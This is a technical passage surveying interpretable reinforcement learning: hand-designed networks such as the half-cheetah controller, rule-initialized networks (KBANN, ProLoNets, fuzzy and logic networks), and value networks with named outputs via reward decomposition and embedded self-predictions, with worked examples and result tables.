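The half-cheetah is a standard test for robot control in simulation. MotrixLab's guide, *Half-Cheetah Robot*, describes a two-dimensional body with a torso and two three-part legs. The agent applies a turning force to each of six joints and has to make the body run forward as fast and as stably as possible. Tjoa and Guan found the movements themselves by trial and error, instead of having an agent discover them in training, and then built a network to produce them.

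They began without a network, applying forces directly to the cheetah's joints in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A simple repeating cycle worked, in which the front thigh swung forward for 25 time steps and the back thigh swung for the next 25. They chose settings such as the frame rate arbitrarily and kept them fixed, noting that other settings might give different results. Next, they applied various forces to the cheetah, let it settle, and saved the coordinates of its body parts relative to the torso. The saved poses included one in which it stands still on both legs.

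The first named units were built from the saved standing pose. A stable-pose unit compares a body part's current coordinate x with its saved value p and outputs the selective activation of (x − p)², which is 1 when the two are equal. Horizontal and vertical coordinates have separate units, and each unit has an inverse, 1 minus its output, that represents "not in the stable pose".

Tjoa and Guan checked these labels before connecting the units to anything. They dropped the simulated cheetah from a short height, let it stand until time step 250, and then swung its front thigh. The stable-pose units were active while it stood and became inactive as the leg moved, while the inverse units did the opposite. This is a small but proper test of the labels, because they knew when the pose changed and could compare the units' activity with it. The test covered only one kind of movement, so it doesn't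 show how the units respond to others, such as a fall.

A fully connected layer then linked the stable-pose units and their inverses to the six joints. The body's current pose now determined the next forces, so feedback replaced the fixed timetable from the first stage. Each set of forces still lasted 25 time steps before the network computed new ones. The cheetah moved forward, and the heights of its body parts rose and fell regularly, which indicates that it wasn't tripping or leaving the ground. Another unit, "backswing", let the designers adjust how far the back thigh swung.

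The judging module and a stop signal were added last. The stop signal is an input called the inhibitor, which is 0 when the cheetah should run and 2 when it should stop. A unit in the judging module responds to it. The True output is stronger when the joints are active and the inhibitor unit is not. The False output is roughly the reverse, so it penalizes a cheetah that keeps moving after being told to stop. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for the fish.

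### What the cheetah results establish

Tjoa and Guan measured the cheetah's distance from its starting point over time, averaged over trials with slightly different starting conditions. With the untrained network, the cheetah ran forward at every backswing they tested, and some backswings made it slightly faster. In a second set of runs, they gave the stop instruction at regular intervals.

According to the paper, the effect of training "is not immediately clear". Training may have made the movement more stable at low backswings in the runs with stop instructions. This is hard to judge because the main text identifies the upper distance plot as the untrained network and the lower one as the trained network, whereas the appendix describes the lower plots as untrained.

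Tjoa and Guan didn't compare the cheetah's speed with that of a standard reinforcement learning agent, so the experiment can't show how much the readable design reduces performance. They also reported no rewards, so readers can't make the comparison themselves. They do show that a few named units can turn a known gait into a controller that responds to the body's pose. The difficult part was finding a gait that works, which happened before the network existed. This was feasible because alternating two thighs is enough to make this body run. For a robot that had to balance on rough ground, a person might not be able to find a gait by testing a few forces.

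### The limits of scaling up

Tjoa and Guan see very complex problems, such as computer vision, as the main limitation. An image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel has a meaning that a designer could use. In lavaland, a stored colour is enough to detect grass because all grass tiles have the same colour. This would not work for real grass, which varies with light, distance and season. A designer may also leave out important variables or misunderstand how they work, and the network would contain the same mistake.

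Tjoa and Guan argue that a complex problem is still solvable in principle if a designer can list all the tasks involved and map each state of the robot to one of them, and if no state requires contradictory actions. The designer could then deal with the tasks one by one, adding a finite number of units or layers for each. This is true but doesn't help much with vision, because nobody knows how to write the mapping from an image to the right task by hand. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that mapping noisy states to actions needs more research.

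Tjoa and Guan expect each unit to keep its meaning however complex the problem is, but they acknowledge that the network as a whole could become too complex. The lavaland robot suggests that this happens early, since 180 weights with known purposes were already too many to tell a working network from a broken one by inspection. SRD also has no general recipe beyond pairing an action network with a judging module. Each new problem needs its own units and often its own loss, and training may not converge. Tjoa and Guan propose looking for ways to keep the weights in readable patterns during training. But the weights of one failed lavaland network already looked readable, so such a constraint would also need a check on the robot's behavior.

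## How can rules that people already know be turned into a trainable network?

Self Reward Design requires a person to choose a suitable weight for every connection. Few experts could do that for their own field, but many could state rules for it, such as "if the cart is right of centre, move left". Since the early 1990s, researchers have used fixed procedures to turn such rules into units, weights and biases, and have then trained the resulting networks. These methods train on labelled examples or rewards from the environment, rather than on the network's own outputs as Self Reward Design does, so training can correct a wrong rule.

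### From a rule to a unit

The method in Towell and Shavlik's *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) is called KBANN. They tested it on classification tasks from biology, not on reinforcement learning. In one task, the network had to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes.

The biologists' rules for promoters form a hierarchy. A sequence is a promoter if it has "contact" and "conformation", and it has contact if certain letters appear in two regions, "minus 35" and "minus 10", which are about 35 and 10 places before the gene. KBANN creates a unit for every conclusion in the rules. "Promoter" becomes the output, and "contact", "conformation", "minus 35" and "minus 10" become hidden units, so the hidden units have names from the start.

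Each unit subtracts a threshold (a bias with the sign reversed) from its weighted sum and passes the result z through the logistic function, or sigmoid:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This gives a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at z = 0. KBANN assigns a weight of 4 to each condition that must be true and −4 to each that must be false. If P conditions must be true, the threshold is (P − ½) × 4.

For example, the made-up rule "eat if there is food here, energy is low and no predator is near" requires two conditions to be true (food here and low energy), so the threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

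| Food here | Energy low | Predator near | Weighted sum | Sum − 6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

The threshold lies halfway between the sum when the rule holds and the sum when it fails by one condition. The e₁ unit in Tjoa and Guan's robot fish has no such threshold.

An "or" unit, which should be active if at least one condition is true, has a threshold of 2. When two rules have the same conclusion and each has several conditions, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and connects both units to an "or" unit. If all the conditions fed a single unit, it could become active when half of each rule's conditions were true, even though neither rule was satisfied.

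A weight of 4 is a compromise between preserving the rules' conclusions and keeping the network trainable. In a chain of rules with two conditions each, the first unit outputs 0.88 when everything holds. The next receives 0.88 twice and outputs 0.74, and a third outputs only 0.48, although every condition in the chain is true. With a weight of 8, the values would settle at about 0.97, but the logistic function is nearly flat there, so gradient descent would change the weights very slowly. Towell and Shavlik chose 4 by experiment. They also had to replace the usual squared error with cross-entropy, because their networks' initial outputs were too close to 0 or 1 for squared error to correct mistakes.

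Before training, KBANN also connects the units to inputs that the rules don't mention, with weights close to zero. These connections have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen them if the rules left out a relevant condition. They can also cause leakage, since the "contact" unit can come to depend on letters that have nothing to do with contact.

On their own, the promoter rules classified none of the 106 test sequences as promoters, although half were. After training, the network built from them made fewer errors on new sequences than six methods that learned only from examples. It needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of its final error rate, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. Towell and Shavlik also trained networks with the same units and connections but random weights. These did worse on new sequences, so the benefit came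 partly from the rules' content and not only from the connections.

The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. On a second DNA task, with sparser rules and about 2,400 training examples, the ordinary network ended up two percentage points ahead. Rules are most useful when data is scarce, as it often is early in reinforcement learning, when an agent may go a long time without reward.

### Giving advice to a Q-learning agent

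*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) applies this method to reinforcement learning. A person watches the agent and can write advice at any time in a simple programming language. The system translates the advice into new hidden units in the agent's Q-network, and Q-learning then continues to train all the weights.

Nandivada's (2000) lecture slides on the 1994 version of the method, *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, give an example from a game with enemies and obstacles. If an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the agent should move east and then north. A new unit combines the two conditions and raises the output for "move east". The second move requires memory, so the network also receives its previous action and the new unit's previous activity as inputs. Another unit uses these inputs to detect that the first step is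 complete and raises the output for "move north".

Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 episodes, gave them one of four pieces of advice and trained them for another 2,000. A comparison group trained for 3,000 episodes without advice.

| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 39.1 |
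| Eliminate enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 46.2 |

Every piece of advice increased all three measures, but advice on eliminating enemies led to the most captures, and advice for an agent that is surrounded led to the longest survival. This is some evidence that the new units still did what their advice described after 2,000 episodes of further training, although nobody switched off individual units to check. The final reward was about the same whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000.

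Advice is awkward to build into a Q-network. Advice such as "move east" identifies the best action, but the network's output for "move east" is supposed to be an expected return. A unit that adds a fixed amount to this output can make the agent choose the right action, but it also makes the estimate too high. Q-learning then has to correct the estimate without losing the advice. A policy network avoids this problem because its outputs only have to rank the actions or give them probabilities.

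### ProLoNets: a decision tree as a policy network

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, build a policy network from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They call these networks ProLoNets, short for Propositional Logic Nets. Each question becomes a unit called a decision node, with the output

D = σ(α(w · x − c))

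Here x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight for each input, c is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the node separates yes from no. D is the probability of taking the "yes" branch, and 1 − D is the probability of taking the "no" branch. Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds a number for every action.

Their example comes from cart-pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed. A person supplies the rule "if the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right". Only position matters, so w = [1, 0, 0, 0], and the centre is at 0, so c = 0. The "yes" leaf is [1, 0], meaning left, and the "no" leaf is [0, 1], meaning right. In the state x = [2, 1, 0, 3], with α at its initial value of 1:

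D = σ(2 − 0) = 0.88

output = 0.88 × [1, 0] + 0.12 × [0, 1] = [0.88, 0.12]

The agent therefore moves left with a probability of 88%. A cart 0.1 to the right of centre would give D = 0.52, which is close to an even chance. If α were 10, the same cart would give 0.73. Silva and Gombolay note that a less confident tree explores more, and they let training adjust α.

When the tree has more questions, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose a second node follows the "yes" branch and outputs 0.9. The two leaves below it have probabilities of 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79 and 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the first node's "no" leaf still has a probability of 0.12. The network multiplies each leaf's numbers by that leaf's probability and adds up the results.

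The paper's main text also applies a softmax to the total, although its worked example doesn't. A softmax turns 0.88 and 0.12 into about 0.68 and 0.32, and would turn even complete certainty, 1 and 0, into about 0.73 and 0.27. With more actions, the rule would have even less influence. In the paper's version of the strategy game StarCraft II, which has 44 actions, the action that the rule recommends would have a probability of at most e/(e + 43), or about 6%. Training can restore the rule's influence by making the leaf numbers larger, but with a softmax the person's instructions would have little effect on the agent at first.

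### Growing new nodes

A tree with three questions may be too simple for a good policy, so ProLoNets can grow. The agent keeps a second, deeper copy of its network, in which each leaf is replaced by a randomly initialized decision node with two random leaves. It acts with the shallow network but trains both. When the new leaves favor particular actions more strongly than the leaf they would replace, the agent adds the new node and its leaves to the shallow network.

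Silva and Gombolay measure decisiveness by entropy, which is high when a leaf spreads its preference evenly over the actions and 0 when it puts everything on one. A leaf grows if

H(old leaf) > H(new leaf 1) + H(new leaf 2) + 0.1

In their example, the old leaf is [0.5, 0.5] and the new ones are [0.9, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.9]. The change narrowly fails the test, though it looks like an obvious improvement, because the old leaf's entropy is 0.69 and the right-hand side is 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.75. New leaves of [0.95, 0.05] and [0.05, 0.95] would pass, with a total of 0.50. The rule is strict because it compares the old entropy with the sum of the new entropies, not their average.

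The nodes that a ProLoNet adds as it grows have no human-given names. They start with random weights on all the inputs, so the grown network is partly a readable tree and partly an ordinary network.

### How much the starting rules help

Silva and Gombolay tested ProLoNets on cart-pole, LunarLander and a StarCraft II minigame in which three soldiers hunt for enemies. One of them wrote the starting trees. The table shows the average reward for the full method, a network that starts from random weights and one that can't grow. The last three columns show the results after they added errors to the rules by reversing the sign of about 5%, 10% or 15% of the weights, thresholds and leaf numbers.

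| Task | Full method | Random start | No growth | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 449 ± 15 | 401 ± 26 | 415 ± 27 | 426 ± 30 | 369 ± 28 | 424 ± 29 |
| LunarLander | 86 ± 33 | 55 ± 19 | 49 ± 20 | 50 ± 22 | 45 ± 22 | 45 ± 22 |
| StarCraft II minigame | 8.9 ± 1.5 | −1.3 ± 0.6 | 8.8 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.1 | 5.9 ± 1.2 | 4.1 ± 1.1 |

Cart-pole is too easy to need rules, and the errors had no consistent effect there. In LunarLander, even the lowest error rate removed the advantage over a random start, though the ranges are wide. The result is clearest in the minigame, where wrong rules reduced the reward by between about a third and just over half but were still far better than no rules. Growth roughly doubled the average in LunarLander and made no difference in the minigame.

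An expert is more likely to forget a condition, or to believe something plausible but false, than to change signs at random. Such mistakes may make all the rules wrong in the same direction. Reversing a sign also has no effect when the value is 0, as the threshold is in the cart-pole example.

In the full game of StarCraft II, the agent that started with rules beat the easiest built-in opponent, while no other agent had won a game after 5,000 episodes. Two of the other agents had access to the same rules. One first imitated the rules' decisions, and the other used the rules only to lay out its connections.

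| Built-in opponent | ProLoNet before training | ProLoNet after training | All other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

The rules only had to be good enough to win occasionally, because an agent that always loses gets very little information about which of its actions were good. An agent that wins one game in ten can compare its wins with its losses and improve from there.

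Silva and Gombolay also made the game easier to describe in rules by replacing mouse movements and individual units with 44 high-level actions, such as constructing a certain building, and by giving the agent counts of units and resources instead of images. Writing the trees took some trial and error. In the minigame, soldiers controlled by a seven-node tree spread out and died quickly, while those controlled by a 15-node tree walked around instead of shooting.

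### Rules from people without training

Silva and Gombolay tested whether other people could write useful rules by asking 15 volunteers to direct two drones that track two wildfires. The volunteers were 21 to 29 years old and mostly computer science students. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they built a decision tree from ready-made checks, such as "Fire 1 is to my west", and four directions of movement. The reward was the negative distance between drones and fires, so values closer to zero are better.

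The volunteers' trees had a median reward of −23 before training, compared with −87 for a ProLoNet with random weights. Training raised the trees' median to −7.9 and the random network's reward to −52, so the typical volunteer's tree did better before training than the random network did after it.

Some of the instructions contained errors. One volunteer, describing a strategy after the session, said the drone should move east if the target was to the west. Training on rewards can remove a mistake like this because moving away from the fire lowers the reward.

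The study shows that people can combine named checks into a useful policy after a short introduction, but not that they could have come up with the checks themselves. The researchers had already reduced the simulation to six meaningful inputs, and that choice supplied much of the knowledge about the task.

### When training makes a good rule worse

Training helped less with a rule that was already good. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, used the same kind of soft decision tree to control the cooling of a simulated house. Electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 pm. Their hand-written rule set the thermostat to 30°C while power was expensive, to 15°C when it was about to become expensive, and to 20°C otherwise. They tuned the rule's temperatures on data from June, trained the other controllers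 on the same month, and tested all the controllers on nine more months.

Overall, the hand-written rule beat both the trained trees and a standard deep reinforcement learning agent. Trees that started from the rule could match its costs in June, but not reliably. With a high learning rate or a lot of exploration, the first training steps moved the tree so far from the rule that it did no better than one with random weights. The rule's weakness was cooling the house in advance even in cool months. Graf and Emami point out that a person could easily add an exception for cold weather, but adding exceptions by hand becomes impractical as problems get more complex.

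They blame the difficulty of training on the sigmoids. A readable tree needs sharp decisions, which means a large α. But the slope of a decision node's output is α × D × (1 − D), where D is the output. At a distance of 1 from the threshold, the slope is 0.20 for α = 1 and only 0.0005 for α = 10. At the threshold, it is 0.25 for α = 1 and 2.5 for α = 10. A sharp node therefore learns almost nothing from most states and changes sharply in response to the few near its threshold. Soft nodes are easy to train, but they mix all their branches in every decision, so a person can't follow a single path to the action.

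### Fuzzy rules: one layer for words, one for rules

People's rules often contain vague words, as in "if the pole leans slightly to the right and is falling slowly, push gently to the right". Fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true, gives such words numerical definitions. In a fuzzy-rule network, one layer computes how well each word fits the situation, the next computes how strongly each rule applies, and the last combines the rules' actions.

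Suppose "slight lean" is fully true at 4°, and its truth value, or membership, falls in a straight line to 0 at 0° and 8°. At 3°, its membership is 0.75. If "falling slowly" has a membership of 0.4, the rule's strength is 0.4, the smaller of the two, because all its conditions must hold. A second rule might be "if the pole is upright, don't push", where the membership of "upright" falls in a straight line from 1 at 0° to 0 at 4°. This rule's strength at 3° is 0.25. If a gentle push is 10 newtons, the average of the two actions, weighted by strength, is (0.4 × 10 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.65 ≈ 6.2 newtons.

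GARIC, which Berenji and Khedkar introduced in *Learning and Tuning Fuzzy Logic Controllers Through Reinforcements* (1992), trains such a network by reinforcement learning. It replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can work, and a second network estimates how well the controller is doing. GARIC learned to balance the pole in cart-pole with a failure signal as its only feedback. Training adjusts where each word's membership peaks and how far it extends, but doesn't change the rules.

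The number of rules is a serious obstacle for larger problems. With three words for each of cart-pole's four inputs, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. LunarLander has eight inputs, two of them yes-or-no signals, which makes 3⁶ × 2² = 2,916. A designer can leave most combinations out, but then has to know which ones matter. Training can also change what the words mean. Unless the designer adds a constraint, "slight lean" can drift until it covers steep leans, even though the wording of the rule stays the same.

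### Logic units that turn back into rules

All the networks described so far start from rules that a person supplies. Logic networks can also learn rules of their own, and a program can read these off the trained weights because each unit can only compute something close to "and" or "or". KBANN's inventors, Towell and Shavlik, had already tried something similar with their networks. They report in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the trained network.

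Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, apply the idea to policy networks. Truth values run from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each unit computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + β), where β = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|)

The unit is an "and" when δ = 1 and an "or" when δ = −1. For example, if two inputs each have a weight of 6, the "and" unit has β = 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6 and y is almost 1. If one is false, the sum is −6 and y is almost −1. The "or" unit has β = 6, so one true input is enough to make y almost 1. The network has a layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units, one for each action. The formula recalculates β whenever the weights change, whereas KBANN sets its thresholds once and training can then change them freely.

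Even so, the formula guarantees a true "and" only if the weights are similar. With weights of 6 and 1, β is −1. If the first input is true and the second is false, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the unit outputs "true" even though one condition is false. A two-input "and" unit ignores the weaker condition if its weight is less than half the stronger one's.

Baugh and colleagues therefore add penalties that push the weights and outputs towards clear values during training. They then remove connections that have little effect and round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. In a short corridor where one position reverses the agent's movements, the resulting policy is simply to go left in position 1 and right otherwise. If the agent sees only the walls and can't tell the positions apart, the best policy is partly random, and the extracted rules include probabilities. For example, the agent goes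 left with 58% probability when there is no wall on either side.

In a harder test, an agent had to turn and pass through three doors. It learned to finish in 26 of 32 training runs, and the rules extracted from 25 of those runs completed the task in the fewest possible steps. Baugh and colleagues then changed the task so that the agent had to use the "toggle" action on the goal instead of walking onto it. They edited the extracted rules by hand and turned them back into weights. The resulting network solved the new task without retraining, while an ordinary network trained on the original task failed.

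These rules take some work to read. One is "toggle if a₃", where a₃ is one of the true-or-false statements that a separate part of the network had learned to produce from the agent's view. Baugh and colleagues found definitions for these statements afterwards by looking for the smallest set of observations that matched each one. So although the logic is interpretable by design, its inputs had to be interpreted post hoc.

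The main difficulty is rounding the weights. In the run that produced no usable rules, one action's "or" unit had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. When only the input with the weight of 0.76 was true, the other two outweighed it, and the unit's sum was about −1.3, so the action stayed off. Rounding made all three weights 6 and raised the sum to 6, which switched the action on alongside another one. In Blackjack, the rules won 40.8% of games, compared with 42.2% for the network they came from. The rules also disagreed with a reference policy in 28% of states, compared with 20% for the network. The rules a person reads can therefore describe a slightly different and worse agent than the trained one.

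Graf and Emami had cleaner results with IBM's logical neural networks. Their starting template turned on the air conditioning if it was hot and power was cheap, or if two meaningless signals were both on. Training reduced the weights of the meaningless signals to 0 and left "hot and power is cheap". They made the sigmoids sharper after each episode so that early learning was smooth and the final rule was clear-cut. But this small simulation was designed so that the best policy was a simple logical rule, and Graf and Emami expect noisier problems to be harder. A person also still has to define words like "hot" as a range of temperatures.

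### What training is allowed to change

The methods differ in which parts of a rule training can alter, and so in how a label can become false.

| Network | What a person supplies | What training changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN and advice-taking Q-networks | Rules or advice | All weights and thresholds, including those of added connections | The set of units, until someone adds more |
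| ProLoNets | A decision tree | Weights, thresholds, sharpness and leaves; new nodes can appear | The order of the original questions |
| GARIC | Rules and first definitions of their words | The definitions of the words | Which words each rule combines |
| Logical neural networks | A template with possible conditions | The weight of each condition | The arrangement of "and" and "or" |
| Neural DNF-MT | The number of units and the penalties | Which conditions each rule includes | A layer of "and" followed by a layer of "or" |

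More freedom lets training repair more kinds of mistakes. If a person leaves the cart's speed out of a rule, GARIC can't add it, but a ProLoNet can give speed a weight in an existing node. The weights in the cart-pole node might change from [1, 0, 0, 0] to [1, 0.5, 0, 0]. A cart 0.5 to the right of centre and moving left at a speed of 2 would then have a sum of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the node's output would lean towards "no" even though the cart is right of centre. That may well be the better decision, since the cart is already moving back, but the node's label no longer describes what it tests.

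## How can the units of a value network be named?

The outputs of a value network predict the future, so an output's name can also define its training target. An output called "fuel" can be trained to predict how much fuel the agent will use, and anyone can later compare its predictions with the actual amount. This partly avoids a problem with networks that start from rules, where training can change what the named units test because the reward depends only on the agent's actions.

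An ordinary value network outputs only one number for each action, its estimated value, or Q-value. Suppose a racing car swerves because the Q-value is 4.0 for swerving and 2.5 for driving straight. These numbers don't show whether the car is avoiding an obstacle or taking a shorter line to the finish, since either would raise the Q-value for swerving.

### Splitting the reward into named parts

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, recover the reasons by keeping the parts of the reward separate. Many reward functions are already sums. The one for OpenAI's Dota 2 agent added up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth, but agents normally receive only the total. If the reward at each step is the sum of parts r_c, then

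Q(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ Σ_c r_{c,t} ] = Σ_c E[ Σ_t γᵗ r_{c,t} ] = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here E means the average over everything that might happen after action a. The middle step works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The network therefore needs one output for each part and action, and the agent takes the action whose outputs have the highest total. Someone still has to split the reward function, although in *TalkToAgent* (2025) a language model does this by rewriting the function's code to return each part separately.

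The racing car might have these values, made up for illustration:

| Action | Progress | Collision | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| Drive straight on | 8.0 | −4.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Difference | −2.0 | +4.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The last row explains the choice. Swerving reduces progress and uses more fuel, but it lowers the expected collision penalty by more than those two losses combined. Without the collision output, the totals would be 4.5 and 7.0 and the car would drive straight, so this output decides the action.

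With ten or more parts, a full row of differences is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of swerving add up to 2.5, and the collision advantage of 4.0 outweighs them, so the short explanation is "collision" alone.

### Why all the parts need the same policy

Each part has to predict what will happen under the policy that the agent actually follows. After a move from s to s′, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues first finds the action with the highest total in the new state, and then uses that action to update every part:

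a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + η [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

These corrections add up to the ordinary Q-learning correction, so splitting the reward doesn't change which policy the agent learns when the values are stored in a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each part's estimate also converges to its correct value under the best overall policy.

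*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) recounts that earlier researchers split rewards into parts to speed up learning. One of their methods, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), estimates the value of each part as if the next action were the best one for that part alone. The collision output would then be a prediction for a driver who cares only about collisions, and the fuel output for one who cares only about fuel, so no single driver could achieve both predictions.

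Juozapaitis and colleagues show the consequences in a small grid world with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. In the cell directly below a treasure worth 15, the HRA agent walked into the wall on its right until the episode ended. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode at once. The table shows why it didn't, with γ at 0.99 and an assumed value of 9 for gold elsewhere on the map:

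| Action | Treasure | Gold, if each part has its own policy | Total | Gold, with one shared policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Right, into the wall | 14.85 | 9 | 23.85 | 0 | 14.85 |

In HRA, the treasure output is calculated as if the agent will take the treasure on its next move, and the gold output as if it will go for the gold. Walking into the wall seems to keep both options open, so the agent does it repeatedly and gets neither. With a shared policy, the gold output is 0 because the agent's next move will be to take the treasure. In five training runs, the shared-policy agents found the best route and their outputs almost matched the exact values, while HRA failed.

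### Finding faults with named values

Named parts also make it easier to find errors that a total would hide. In LunarLander, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA predicted large positive values for parts of the reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. A total that was too high by the same amount wouldn't look impossible. The researchers traced the error to the optimizer, which sets the size of each weight change. It had pushed some estimates slightly above zero early in training, and later updates had amplified the error.

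*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses decomposition mainly for this kind of diagnosis. It covers actor-critic methods, which train a policy network and a value network together, and gives the value network one output per reward part. The reward in LunarLander has nine parts, including penalties for crashing and for using each type of engine, and a reward for landing.

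Their agent landed well, but when they compared each output with the reward that followed, they found a fault in the "landing" output. All nine predictions were flat at the end of a flight, which was right for most of them, but the landing prediction should have been rising. With a landing reward of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value climbs from about 78 to 100 over the last 25 steps.

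The cause was in the simulator, which waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. The craft is motionless during this time, so the network's inputs stay the same and its output can't change. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. They trained one landing predictor with this input and one without it on 2,000 recorded flights, and tested both on 200 successful landings. With the new input, the correlation between predicted and actual returns over the last 25 steps rose from 0.521 to 0.996, and the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05. This shows that they had found the cause of the bad predictions, but they didn't test whether the new input improves the agent's flying.

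MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each part's influence, which is how much the agent's action would change if that part were left out of the total. Even a large part has no influence if it is the same for every action. In a walking task with obstacles, the penalty for falling had much more influence early in training than the reward for moving forward, and many agents stood still. The researchers cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and raised it back towards 1 over about a million training steps. The agents then made more forward progress early on.

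Learning many values is harder than learning one, and a straightforward version of the method did worse than the standard algorithm. A corrected version matched or slightly exceeded the standard algorithm's performance across eight tasks, but in the walking task it ran at 26 training steps per second instead of 174.

The parts also describe only the agent's current policy. If a designer doubles the weight on fuel, the new totals show how good the current behaviour is by the new standard, not how the agent would behave after retraining. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It values the actions of all 22 players using data from 95 Japanese league matches, and keeps the predicted tactical quantities separate from their weights so that an analyst can change the priorities and recompute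 the values. But the predictions come from how the teams played, and a team with other priorities would play differently.

### Computing the value from named predictions

Some reward functions have nothing to split. If a game pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the only available name is "win". Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, therefore let people choose other future quantities to predict, such as the damage that each type of soldier will do. Their model, called ESP, consists of two networks:

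Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The first network, Q_F, takes in the situation and an action and predicts the chosen quantities. The second, C, computes the Q-value only from these predictions. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the quantities are the parts of the reward and C adds them up.

The two networks have separate training targets. If F is the list of quantities observed at one step, and a⁺ is again the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, the targets are

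for Q_F: F + γ Q_F(s′, a⁺)

for C: r + β Q(s′, a⁺)

where β is the discount factor for the reward. Errors in the Q-value change only the weights of C, which treats the predictions as fixed inputs. This protects the labels, because training can't turn the "damage" unit into something else that happens to be useful for earning reward. The predictions do change when the policy changes, as they should.

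Lin and colleagues tested ESP on three tasks, with ten training runs for each agent. In LunarLander, the predictions covered distance to the goal, speed, tilt, contact of each leg, engine use and safe landing. In cart-pole, one version predicted how long the cart and pole would stay within safe ranges of position, angle and speed. On both tasks, ESP reached similar performance to standard deep Q-learning after about the same amount of experience.

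The third task was Tug of War, a game that Lin and colleagues built in StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that send soldiers along two lanes towards each other's bases. An ESP agent with 17 predictions won nearly all its games against a fixed opponent. A network with the same layers but no training targets for the 17 middle units consistently failed to learn. This 17-unit bottleneck was therefore harmful unless the units were also trained to predict something useful.

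The choice of predictions probably helped a lot. Four of the 17 units each give the probability that a particular base will be the weakest when the game ends. Two of the bases belong to the opponent, so adding the outputs for those two gives almost exactly the chance of winning. This left C with little to compute. Designers may not find such convenient quantities for other tasks.

Explaining a choice takes an extra step because C doesn't simply add up its inputs. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which averages the slope of C for each prediction along a straight line from one action's predictions to the other's, then multiplies that average by the change in the prediction. Suppose C multiplied two predictions, giving 3 × 2 = 6 for one action and 1 × 1 = 1 for the other. The average slope is 1.5 for the first prediction and 2 for the second. The first prediction accounts for 1.5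 × (3 − 1) = 3 and the second for 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, which add up to the full difference of 5.

These explanations exposed a fault in the cart-pole agent. Near the right end of the track, it correctly chose to push left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image state near the left end, it wrongly chose to push left again, this time because of the pole's angle, according to the explanation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent had rarely been in such situations during training.

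### A separate module for each question

Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, names whole modules after the questions they are for. The agent moves through a grid with obstacles. A shared set of layers processes the map together with the question, and passes the result to one of several modules:

| Module | Output |
|---|---|
| Reachability | The cells that the agent can reach within a given number of steps |
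| Path | A route to a goal and its length |
| Comparison | Which of two goals is preferable |
| Policy | A probability for each action |

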